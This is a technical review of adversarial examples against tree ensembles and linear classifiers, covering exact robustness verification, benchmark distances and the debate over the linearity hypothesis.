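# What adversarially vulnerable tree ensembles imply for linearity and gradient explanations of adversarial examples

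## Adversarial examples, tree ensembles and zero gradients

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although the model classified the original correctly. In the best-known cases, a faint pattern of pixel changes makes a neural network mislabel a photograph that looks unchanged to a person. Several explanations of this weakness depend on how neural networks compute. The linearity hypothesis attributes it to models behaving almost linearly on inputs with many features. Other explanations use the input gradient, which is the list of rates at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes.

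Random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, also have adversarial examples, which is awkward for explanations based on linearity or gradients. Their output changes only in jumps, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. Yet *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) compared seven kinds of model that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s and found that the forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to fool. Tree ensembles are widely used, especially on tabular data (rows of measurements such as patient records or network logs). *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a popular boosting system and reports that all of the top ten teams in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, used it. Most of the evidence on how easily tree ensembles are fooled comes from handwritten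 digits, small clothing images and tabular data. Little of it comes from large photographs, which are used in much of the work on neural networks.

### Measuring a small change

"Slightly" needs a ruler, and researchers use four. Suppose an input has three features and someone changes them by 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

- The L0 norm counts the features that changed: 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.7.
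- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature: 0.4.

The choice of norm matters a lot when there are many features. An MNIST digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Nobody would notice a shift of 0.01 in every pixel, which has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 but an L1 norm of 7.84 and an L0 norm of 784. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all four norms.

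The adversarial distance of an input x is the size, in a given norm, of the smallest change that flips the model's prediction. For a classifier c, it is the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all inputs x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x). This distance is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features, so many of the studies rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.

Adversarial distance is defined for a single input. To describe a whole model, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use the robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the model can be made to mislabel by a change no larger than a budget ε. This includes inputs that the model already gets wrong, since they need no change. The robust test error equals the ordinary test error at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows.

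### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no conditions, each on a single feature. *Decision Trees*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, gives a small example that distinguishes three species of iris. If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the tree assigns the flower to the first species; if it is wider than that but at most 1.75 cm, to the second; otherwise, to the third. The chain ends in leaves, each of which holds a fixed output, either a number or a set of class probabilities. A stump is a tree with a single split, which tests one feature against one threshold.

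Decision trees are trained greedily. The algorithm tries every feature and every candidate threshold (scikit-learn uses the midpoints between neighbouring values in the training data), keeps the split that best separates the classes, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. The trained tree is a step function. It gives different labels to flowers with petals of 0.79 and 0.81 cm, but the same label to flowers with petals of 0.81 and 1.74 cm.

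Single trees tend to overfit their training data, so a random forest combines many of them. In the version Breiman (2001) used for the experiments in *Random Forests*, each tree gets its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original, and the algorithm chooses each split from a small random group of features. The trees therefore make partly different mistakes, and a vote among them cancels some of these out. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, that library averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes. Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison used a scikit-learn forest with 80 trees.

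Boosting builds trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) describes the procedure. For squared error, the model starts as a constant, the average of the training targets. Each step then computes the residuals, the gaps between the targets and the current predictions, fits a small tree to them and adds that tree to the model. For other measures of error, a derivative replaces the residual, namely the rate at which the error on a training example would fall if the model's output on that example increased. The "gradient" in "gradient boosting" refers to this derivative. It is taken with respect to the model's outputs during training, not with respect to the input, and a gradient-boosted model has no more of a useful input gradient than a forest does.

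Trained forests and boosted models have the same form. With two classes, the model adds up or averages one leaf value per tree to get a score, and the label depends on which side of a cut-off the score falls. If the cut-off is zero, the sign of the score gives the label.

An input reaches a given leaf if it satisfies a list of conditions such as "feature 3 is at most 0.4" and "feature 7 is above 0.1". These conditions define a box with sides parallel to the axes. Together, the boxes of all the trees divide the input space into smaller boxes. Inside each smaller box, every tree stays in one leaf, so the score is constant and its gradient is exactly zero. At a border, at least one tree switches leaf and the score can jump, and the gradient does not exist where it jumps. The gradient is still zero "almost everywhere", because the borders are infinitely thin and an input drawn from a continuous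 distribution lands on one with probability zero.

The jumps need not all go in the same direction. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, trained an XGBoost model to estimate whether a breast mass is malignant. They gradually increased one feature, a measure of indentations in the cell outlines that normally suggests cancer, and held the others fixed. Within a tiny range of that feature, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose sharply again. Three oncologists judged this to be a model error. A search chose the values of the other features, so the example shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often real patients have values close to these.

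### A model with two trees

An example small enough to work by hand has two features and two stumps. Tree 1 gives −2 if x1 < 0.3 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −0.5 if x2 < 0.6 and +1 otherwise. The score is their sum, and it takes four values:

| | x2 < 0.6 | x2 ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 < 0.3 | −2.5 | −1 |
| x1 ≥ 0.3 | +0.5 | +2 |

For example, an input at (0.2, 0.5) whose true label is negative has a score of −2.5, which looks like a comfortable margin, and the gradient there is zero in both directions. Raising x1 to 0.25 or even 0.299 doesn't change the score. At 0.3, the first tree switches from −2 to +1, so the score becomes +0.5 and the predicted label flips. Raising x2 by 0.1 instead also crosses a threshold, but the score only rises to −1, so the predicted label stays negative.

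So the adversarial distance of this input is 0.1 in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and 1 in the L0 norm. It counts as safe with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 but adds to the robust test error with a budget of 0.1. Two thresholds are equally close to the input, and only one of them changes the prediction when crossed, but the gradient is zero towards both. The usual attacks on neural networks step along the gradient of the error, so on this model they would never leave the starting point, and their failure would not be evidence that the model is robust.

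### Finding the nearest flip without a gradient

A tree ensemble's output is constant within each of finitely many boxes. This defeats gradient attacks, but it also means that one can in principle go through the boxes and pick the nearest one with the other label.

For a single tree, the exact adversarial distance can be computed in time linear in the size of the tree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the box of every leaf and then, for each leaf with a different label, how far each feature must move to get inside. A feature already within the box's range does not move, and any other moves to the nearest side. The smallest such change over all these leaves is the exact adversarial distance.

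An ensemble is harder because its prediction depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰ combinations, though most are impossible because no input lies in all the boxes at once. Chen and colleagues represent the problem as a graph. The nodes are the leaves whose boxes come within the budget ε of the input, and a line joins two leaves when their boxes overlap. Because the boxes have parallel sides, if every pair in a set overlaps, the whole set has a point in common. Each possible combination is therefore a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, with one node from each tree. The input has an adversarial example within ε if some such clique's leaf values add up to the opposite sign from the original prediction. Repeating the test with different values of ε narrows down the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

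In the two-tree model, only one leaf per tree is reachable with a budget of 0.05, so there is one clique, with a score of −2.5. With a budget of 0.1, both leaves of both trees are reachable, which gives four cliques, including the one with a score of +0.5.

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier written the same search as an integer program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold gets a variable that is 1 if the changed input lies below it and 0 if not. In the example, with variables p1 and p2, the score is 2 − 3·p1 − 1.5·p2, which must be at least zero. The size of the change in the L1 norm is 0.1·(1 − p1) + 0.1·(1 − p2), because each threshold is 0.1 away. The smallest change that meets the constraint has p1 = 0 and p2 = 1, so it crosses only the first threshold. Deeper trees need further variables for the leaves,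 and constraints that keep everything consistent (an input below 0.3 must also be below 0.5), but the principle is the same and no step involves a derivative.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding the closest adversarial example for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no method solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all hold at once. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs +1 if the clause holds and, if it fails, minus the number of clauses. A single failure therefore makes the total negative, so finding any input with a positive score, at any distance, means solving the 3-SAT problem.

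These worst cases don't determine how long the search takes on trained models, where results are mixed. The integer program found exact distances for Kantchelian and colleagues' ordinary forest and their 1,000 boosted trees, but had not finished after a day on their boosted model trained to resist attack. On a 200-tree digit model also trained for robustness, Chen and colleagues report that the integer program took about ten minutes per image and their own method took 12.6 seconds. Their method is faster because it stops early and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the distance. It splits the trees into small groups, finds the most damaging value each group could produce within the budget, and adds these values without checking that the groups' boxes overlap. If even this pessimistic total leaves the label unchanged, no adversarial example exists within the budget.

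Stumps avoid this difficulty, at least in the L-infinity norm. Each stump depends on one feature, and the norm limits the change to each feature separately, so Andriushchenko and Hein can find the worst value of each feature independently and add up the results. For T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T, little more than the time needed to sort the thresholds.

An attack, by contrast, gives only an upper bound on the distance, because there may be a nearer misclassified input than the one it finds. A failed attack proves nothing about the distance. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared several attacks on a boosted digit model with the integer program. An attack that sees only the predicted labels and searches along the decision boundary found L-infinity changes almost 14 times the exact minimum. The paper's own attack, which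 moves from one combination of leaves to the next, came within about twice the minimum. Relying on the first attack would have made the model seem far more robust than it was and led to an underestimate of its robust test error.

Exact search can also prove that a tree ensemble resists attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied Kantchelian and colleagues' program to forests and boosted trees that detect network intrusions. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, typically by up to about a factor of two. The program proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled attack records would still be detected. Zaro had not expected this and suggests, without having checked, that many of the splits use features the attacker could not change. Tree ensembles are therefore not fragile under every set of allowed changes, and a claim that one is fragile has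 to specify the set.

When an attacker can change every feature, as in the digit experiments, tiny changes flip the predictions of ordinary forests and boosted trees. Yet these models have no slope along which small changes could add up and no gradient for an attacker to follow. This may refute the explanations based on linearity and gradients, or it may only limit them to models that have slopes.

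## How small the adversarial distances of forests and boosted trees are

In the digit comparison, the forest and the boosted trees were the easiest models to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their models on 11,876 MNIST images of handwritten 2s and 6s and tested them on another 1,990. The boosted model misclassified five test images (0.25%) and the forest four (0.20%), so poor accuracy can't explain why small changes fooled them.

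### Seven models, two digits

The other five models were two linear classifiers and three non-linear ones. An integer program could compute the exact adversarial distance for five of the seven models. For the remaining two, Kantchelian and colleagues had to rely on attacks, which give only upper bounds on that distance.

| Model | How it computes a score | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Sum of 1,000 trees of depth 4 | Exact |
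| Random forest | Average of 80 trees | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | Weighted sum of pixels, with the weight concentrated on few of them | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | Weighted sum of pixels, with the weight spread more evenly | Exact |
| Convex Polytope Machine (CPM) | Largest of 30 linear functions for one digit, minus the largest of 30 for the other | Exact |
| RBF-SVM | Weighted sum of smooth similarities to training images | Upper bounds |
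| Neural network | Three hidden layers | Upper bounds |

The non-linear models all had similar, very low error rates, and the two linear models had higher error rates. Kantchelian and colleagues then picked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change, in each of the four norms, that would flip the model's label.

The two tree ensembles were the least robust models in every norm. The RBF-SVM seemed the hardest to fool, and the network and the CPM were about equally robust. The linear model with the L1 penalty was more robust than the trees. It was less robust than its L2 counterpart because a small change to one of its few heavily weighted pixels shifts its score a lot.

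The paper shows these distances as box plots, but an earlier version, which did not include a forest, gives the boosted model's median distance in the L0 norm: 8 of an image's 784 pixels had to change before the model mislabelled it. Retraining on adversarial examples raised the median to 30, about twice the CPM's, so the CPM's median must have been roughly 15.

The ranking is biased against the trees because their distances are exact, while the network's are upper bounds. The network's true distances may be shorter than the plotted ones, so the gap between the trees and the network could be narrower than it looks. The benchmark doesn't show how much narrower.

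The comparison with the CPM doesn't have this problem, because both distances are exact and both models are accurate. The CPM is also a non-linear model, since its score consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, much like the score of a small network with piecewise-linear units. So on this task, the trees were easier to fool than a non-linear model of similar accuracy. One pair of digits, one small network and 100 images are too little evidence to conclude that trees are easier to fool than networks in general.

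### Exact distances on nine datasets

The best numbers come from the verification paper by Chen and colleagues, who ran the integer program on normally trained boosted models for nine datasets. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured distance in the L-infinity norm, so a distance of 0.01 means no feature has to move by more than 1% of its range. The last column of the table gives the average distance an attack found on the same models.

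| Dataset | Features | Test accuracy | Exact average distance | Inputs in exact average | Attack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| webspam (web pages) | 254 | 99.2% | 0.00076 | 500 | 0.027 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 28 | 76.0% | 0.0028 | 50 | 0.015 |
| MNIST (ten digits) | 784 | 98.0% | 0.011 | 50 | 0.070 |
| Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing) | 784 | 90.3% | 0.014 | 50 | 0.048 |
| covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 87.7% | 0.028 | 50 | 0.058 |
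| ijcnn1 (a competition dataset) | 22 | 98.0% | 0.030 | 500 | 0.047 |
| diabetes (patients) | 8 | 77.3% | 0.049 | at most 154 | 0.064 |
| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 784 | 99.8% | 0.057 | 500 | 0.152 |
| breast-cancer (tumours) | 10 | 96.4% | 0.210 | at most 137 | 0.221 |

The image rows are the easiest to interpret because pixel values have a fixed scale. MNIST pixels take 256 shades of grey, so 0.011 is about three shades, a change nobody would see. Researchers studying neural networks commonly allow a change of 0.3 on MNIST, 27 times as large.

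The 0.011 is an average over only 50 digits, because the program took about six minutes per digit. Chen and colleagues' faster method gives some reason to trust it anyway. That method returns a guaranteed lower bound, which also averaged 0.011 on 500 MNIST digits. Across the nine datasets, the average bound was never less than 66% of the exact average. If that also holds for the 500 digits, their true average is at most about 0.017.

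The boosted model that separates only 2s from 6s has an average adversarial distance five times as large as the ten-digit model's. That may be because an attacker can aim for any of nine wrong labels when there are ten digits, but only one when there are two. But the models also differ in the number and depth of their trees (200 of depth 8 against 1,000 of depth 4), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

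The results for tabular data need more careful interpretation. When one extreme value stretches a feature's range, ordinary inputs can be crowded into a small part of the scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.00076 might then be noticeable for an ordinary web page, even though it is tiny compared with the full range. We can't tell from the averages how much this affects webspam or HIGGS, so we can't conclude that the webspam model is 14 times as fragile as the digit model.

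The HIGGS and diabetes models are wrong about a quarter of the time, so many of their inputs are presumably hard cases close to the other class, and their short adversarial distances are not very surprising. But the webspam and ten-digit models have very short distances, which is puzzling because they classify 99.2% of pages and 98.0% of digits correctly.

### How much attacks overstate the distance

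On the ten-digit model, the attack's average distance of 0.070 is more than six times the exact average of 0.011, although the attack's average covers 500 digits and the exact one covers 50. For webspam, both averages cover 500 pages, and the attack's is about 35 times the exact one. On the breast-cancer model, which has just four trees, the attack's average is only 5% too high.

The attack, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, uses only the model's predicted labels. It picks a direction, measures the distance to the first label change in that direction, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. This works well if the boundary is smooth nearby. But in an ensemble of a hundred or more trees, the nearest region with another label can be a small box that such a search easily misses.

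A cruder attack does worse even on single trees. It starts from the leaf that an input falls into, looks for a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes the features needed to reach it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, tested it on a single tree trained on the diabetes data and found an average distance of 0.206, compared with the exact average of 0.060. Leaves that are close together in the tree's diagram can be far apart in the input space, because the split that separates them may lie far from the input.

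### Single trees, forests and boosting

The paper on robust trees gives exact L-infinity distances for normally trained single trees, boosted models and forests, so we can check whether the vulnerability comes from adding up many trees. The averages come from about 100 correctly classified inputs per dataset, so the boosted figures differ slightly from those in the verification paper. Test accuracy is in brackets.

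| Model | breast-cancer | diabetes | MNIST 2 versus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.173 (94.2%) | 0.060 (74.7%) | not tested |
| Boosted trees | 0.201 (96.4%) | 0.047 (77.3%) | 0.064 (99.8%) |
| Random forest | 0.244 (99.3%) | 0.072 (76.0%) | 0.121 (98.3%) |

Single trees have adversarial distances in the same range as the ensembles, so combining trees doesn't explain the ensembles' fragility, at least on these two small tabular datasets. On a third, ionosphere, which has 34 features, a single tree with 92.9% accuracy had an average distance of 0.096.

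The forests did best in all three columns. On the digits, the forest's distance was almost twice that of the boosted model, though the forest also misclassified more test images (1.7%, against 0.2%). A distance of 0.121 is about 31 shades of grey, which a person could notice but would rarely make a 2 look like a 6. Claims about "tree ensembles" that rest only on boosted models may therefore overstate how fragile forests are.

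Chen and colleagues also ran the integer program in the L1 and L2 norms, and comparing the norms gives an idea of how many features the smallest changes involve. A change to just one feature has the same size in L1, L2 and L-infinity. For the single diabetes tree, the average smallest changes in these norms are 0.075, 0.065 and 0.060, which are so close that nearly all of a typical change must be in one feature. This makes sense because an input often has to cross only one threshold to reach a neighboring leaf.

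For the boosted digit model, the average adversarial distances are 0.721 in L1, 0.182 in L2 and 0.064 in L-infinity. The smallest adversarial change depends a lot on the norm, and minimizing the largest change to any pixel means changing many pixels. But even the L1 distance is smaller than the change of 1 needed to turn a single pixel from black to white. On average, changes that total 0.721 across the whole image are enough to switch the model's prediction from 2 to 6 or the reverse.

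Although many pixels can take part in an attack, the same ones tend to change repeatedly. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues used the integer program to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for an MNIST task and another 10,000 for webspam. For each task, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples, and many never changed at all. This fits Zaro's guess that the intrusion detectors resisted attack because many of their splits use features the attacker couldn't change.

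### Depth and number of trees

Boosted models can be easy to fool even when their trees are shallow and their boundaries are therefore simpler. Andriushchenko and Hein trained ordinary boosted models of several depths and computed their robust test error at perturbation budgets customary for neural networks. On 2s and 6s, with a budget of 0.3, the robust test error was 99.9% for stumps, 100% for trees of depth 2, 89.6% for depth 4 and 95.1% for depth 8. The same models misclassified only 0.4% to 1.7% of the unperturbed images. On sandals and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the robust test error was at least 99.8% at every depth.

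A budget of 0.3 is large enough for an attacker to turn black pixels dark grey and white pixels light grey across the entire image, which leaves the digit readable but removes more than half of its contrast. Since the average distance is about 0.06, near-total failure at 0.3 is expected, and the robust test error at that budget is weak evidence of how the depths would compare at smaller ones.

The number of trees has no consistent effect either. In the paper on robust trees, the attack that uses only predicted labels found an average distance of 0.033 on the ten-digit task with 20 trees and 0.072 with 200. On the forest-cover data, the distance fell from 0.066 with 20 trees to 0.055 with 200. These distances are upper bounds from an attack that can be off by a factor of six, so neither trend is strong evidence of an effect.

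### Traffic signs and photographs

Ordinary boosted trees are fairly robust on some image tasks. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained them to tell apart pairs of German traffic signs, using colour images with 3,072 features and allowing changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. On the task of telling a 100 km/h speed limit sign from a roadworks sign, trees of depth 4 had a test error of 0.9% and a robust test error of 6.0%. The model therefore made about a dozen errors on the 1,380 test images, and an attacker could add about 70 more.

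This budget is a tenth of the one for the 2s and 6s, but the smaller budget isn't the whole explanation. The 50 digits behind the exact MNIST average have an average distance of 0.011, so at most 18 of them can have a distance above the traffic-sign budget of 0.031. At least 32 of the 50 would therefore flip within a budget that adds errors on only about 5% of the traffic signs.

The result depends on the pair of signs and on the model. With the same budget and depth, the robust test error for telling a 30 km/h limit from a 70 km/h limit was 31.4%, though the model already misclassified 14.2% of those images without an attack. On the easier pair, the robust test error was 13.4% with trees of depth 2 and 19.7% with trees of depth 8, and these models also made more errors without an attack.

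Andriushchenko and Hein counted how often each pixel appears in the models' splits and found that the traffic-sign models rely mainly on a few pixels and ignore almost all the others. A speed limit sign is round and a roadworks sign is triangular, so some pixels probably fall on the sign in one class and on the background in the other. The difference in brightness or colour at those pixels could be much larger than 8/255, so a split's threshold could be far from the pixel's values in both classes. Relying on fixed pixels also makes the models fragile when images are shifted, and Andriushchenko and Hein expect that a shift of several pixels would ruin the models' performance.

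That is also why this evidence doesn't extend easily to photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even Andriushchenko and Hein's robustly trained trees mislabelled 58.5% of the unaltered images. Their guaranteed upper bound on the robust test error at 8/255 was 74.7%, within the 68.0% to 79.7% range of four convolutional networks also trained for provable robustness. But because the trees mislabelled most images before any attack, they had few correct predictions to attack.

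## The linearity hypothesis and its record on linear models and networks

Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, suggested that these inputs sit in tiny pockets scattered densely through the input space, and that the networks' extreme non-linearity makes the pockets possible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. ReLU and maxout units compute piecewise linear functions, and engineers prefer them because they make networks easier to train. Sigmoid units are curved, but engineers tune them to stay mostly in the nearly linear part of the curve.

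The linearity hypothesis combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.
- It is the primary cause of adversarial examples in neural networks.
- It explains transfer, the success against one model of an adversarial example made for another, because networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier for that data.

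### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the input x changes by η, the score w·x changes by w·η. If no feature may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every feature with a positive weight increases by ε and every feature with a negative weight decreases by ε. Each feature then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. With n features and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

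The L-infinity size of this change is ε regardless of the number of features n, but its effect on the score grows with n. With 784 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and an invisible change of ε = 0.01, each pixel contributes only 0.001, but together they shift the score by 0.784. If the changes have random signs instead, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is 0.028, 28 times smaller. So a model can tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to deliberate changes of the same size.

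Goodfellow and colleagues also note that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. They argue that a classifier should ignore changes that small, but a linear one with enough features can change its answer because of them.

The same reasoning gives the exact adversarial distance of a linear classifier. To flip the label, w·η has to cancel the score. The most a change of a given size can shift the score is that size times the dual norm of the weights. Which dual norm applies depends on how the size of the change is measured. The adversarial distance is therefore the absolute score divided by the dual norm. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) state the equivalent condition that an attack with budget ε exists exactly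 when ε times the dual norm is at least the absolute score.

For 784 weights of size 0.1 and a score of 5, the distances are:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the weights | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Sum of absolute weights (L1): 78.4 | 5 / 78.4 ≈ 0.064 |
| L2 | Euclidean length (L2): 2.8 | 5 / 2.8 ≈ 1.8 |
| L1 | Largest absolute weight (L-infinity): 0.1 | 5 / 0.1 = 50 |

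Moving every pixel by about 16 of the 256 shades of grey is enough to flip this classifier. Changing only a few pixels can't flip it, because turning one pixel from black to white shifts the score by only 0.1, and an attacker would have to do this to at least 50 pixels. (The formula also allows pixels to become darker than black. If half of the required moves are impossible for that reason, the L-infinity distance doubles to about 0.13.) The boosted model for 2s and 6s has the same average L-infinity distance, but its average L1 distance is about 70 times smaller.

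### One-step attacks on networks

Goodfellow and colleagues attack a network by treating it as linear. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It takes a single step, and for a linear model with two classes, no other attack with the same L-infinity budget raises the loss more. The method raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

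They also ran the attack on ten-digit MNIST models with a budget of 0.25:

| Model | How it computes a score | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | Weighted sum of pixels for each digit | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | Layers of units that output the largest of several linear functions | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | Similarity to a stored centre, which fades quickly with distance | 55.4% | 1.2% (on its mistakes) |

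The maxout network was almost as easy to fool as the linear model, as the hypothesis predicts. A control experiment also supports the idea that adversarial changes have to line up with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, and the attack still produced an error rate of at least 86.2%. When they trained a network on adversarial examples instead, the error rate fell to 17.9%.

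However, 0.25 is nearly as large as the budget of 0.3 in the tests of boosted trees, so these error rates are also weak evidence about small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues do show that a much smaller budget of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, mislabel an image, but this is a single example. The attack can also succeed on a network that isn't linear along the whole step, as long as the gradient points roughly towards a region with another label and the step ends there.

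The result for the RBF network is harder to interpret. The attack made it mislabel more than half of the images, but its average confidence was only 1.2% when it was wrong, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune because of this low confidence, but an adversarial example doesn't require a confident mistake. The comparison also favours the RBF network, because a one-step attack is optimal against a linear two-class model but may work poorly against a strongly curved one. The RBF-SVM's apparent robustness in Kantchelian and colleagues' benchmark has a similar weakness, because the evidence for it comes only from attacks.

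To test the claim about transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to the softmax classifier and the RBF network. On images that both models in a pair got wrong, the softmax classifier picked the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%. This is what one would expect if the maxout network resembled a linear classifier. But two models that picked among the nine wrong digits at random would agree only 11% of the time, so the RBF network's 54.3% also needs explaining. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute it to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. Another possibility is that some digits, such as 4 and 9, look alike, and any reasonable model would confuse them. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that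 models share.

### Linear models that resist attack

Linear behaviour in high dimensions does not always make a classifier easy to fool. Tanay and Griffin (2016) constructed a linear classifier that is hard to fool in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. In their 100 × 100 pixel images, the left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 5,000 images of each class. It learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel in the right half roughly equally, and it classified new images perfectly.

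The dual-norm formula shows why this model is robust. With a weight of 1 on each of the 5,000 pixels on the right and a cut-off halfway between the classes, every image scores 2,500 or −2,500. The L-infinity distance is 2,500 / 5,000 = 0.5, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and the resulting image really is halfway between the classes. This model has almost 13 times as many features as the 784-weight example, but its adversarial distance is about eight times as large.

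Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that Tanay and Griffin refuted the linear account's predictions that all linear classifiers are vulnerable and that more dimensions make the problem worse. The toy example does refute the first prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues also made the weaker claim that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and the ε·m·n derivation establishes this.

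Tanay and Griffin object that the growth of ε·m·n with dimension matters only relative to the score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the two stays constant. In the 784-weight example, ten times as many pixels would raise a score of 5 to 50 and leave the L-infinity distance at 0.064.

Tanay and Griffin checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave them about fifty times as many dimensions. Linear SVMs had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test images took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the added dimensions did not make the model easier to fool.

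In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) find that the effect of an L-infinity attack on a network grows as √n, where n is the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to n as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. Engineers usually start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the scores about the same size regardless of n. The sum of the absolute weights then grows as √n, and so does the effect of the attack. This slower growth still makes larger inputs more vulnerable.

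The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how the score grows with the number of pixels, n. In an enlarged digit, the new pixels repeat the old ones, so the score for the right class grows at the same rate as the change an attacker can make to it. With random weights, the pixels' contributions to the score partly cancel, so the score grows only as √n, while the attacker's contributions all have the same sign and add up in proportion to n. Under that assumption, ten times as many pixels would cut the distance in the 784-weight example from 0.064 to about 0.020.

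Trained networks could fall anywhere between these cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect of dimension persisted after both ordinary and robust training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they increased regularisation, which penalises a model for being too sensitive or having large weights. This may also help explain Tanay and Griffin's result, since they regularised their digit SVMs more heavily than was best for accuracy.

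Robust linear models are a special case in the setting Vilucchio and colleagues studied, where the true labels also follow a linear rule. They count an attack only if it leaves the true score unchanged, so the attacker can't succeed by turning the input into a real member of the other class. For Gaussian inputs and a model whose errors point in random directions, they proved that such an attack exists for almost every input in high dimensions unless the model's weights align perfectly with the true weights.

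Near-perfect alignment helps, but less so as the number of features grows. If the correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.99, their formula implies that flipping the prediction for an input with a typical score takes an L2 change of about a quarter of the input's length with 784 features, and about 2.5% with 78,400. Tanay and Griffin's toy SVM avoids this problem because its weights match the true rule almost exactly. Its two classes are also separated by a wide gap, which Gaussian inputs don't have. Vilucchio and colleagues note that models that use only a few features can also behave differently.

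Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images in the toy problem with pure noise, so that no classifier could do better than a 2.5% error rate. A regularised SVM still learned nearly the right weights and had only very weak adversarial examples. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and barely perceptible changes flipped its labels. Both models are linear and have 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can account for the difference between them. Tanay and Griffin explain it by how close the boundary lies to the data.

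They also question whether we can learn much from the digit experiments about networks that classify photographs. The changes that fool a linear model on 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and resemble fine-grained noise. The two models' adversarial examples may therefore have different causes.

### Whether networks are linear enough

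A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes at the borders between them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every border along a straight line between two inputs. They used it to compare the path from an image to its one-step adversarial example with the path to a randomly changed image at the same distance.

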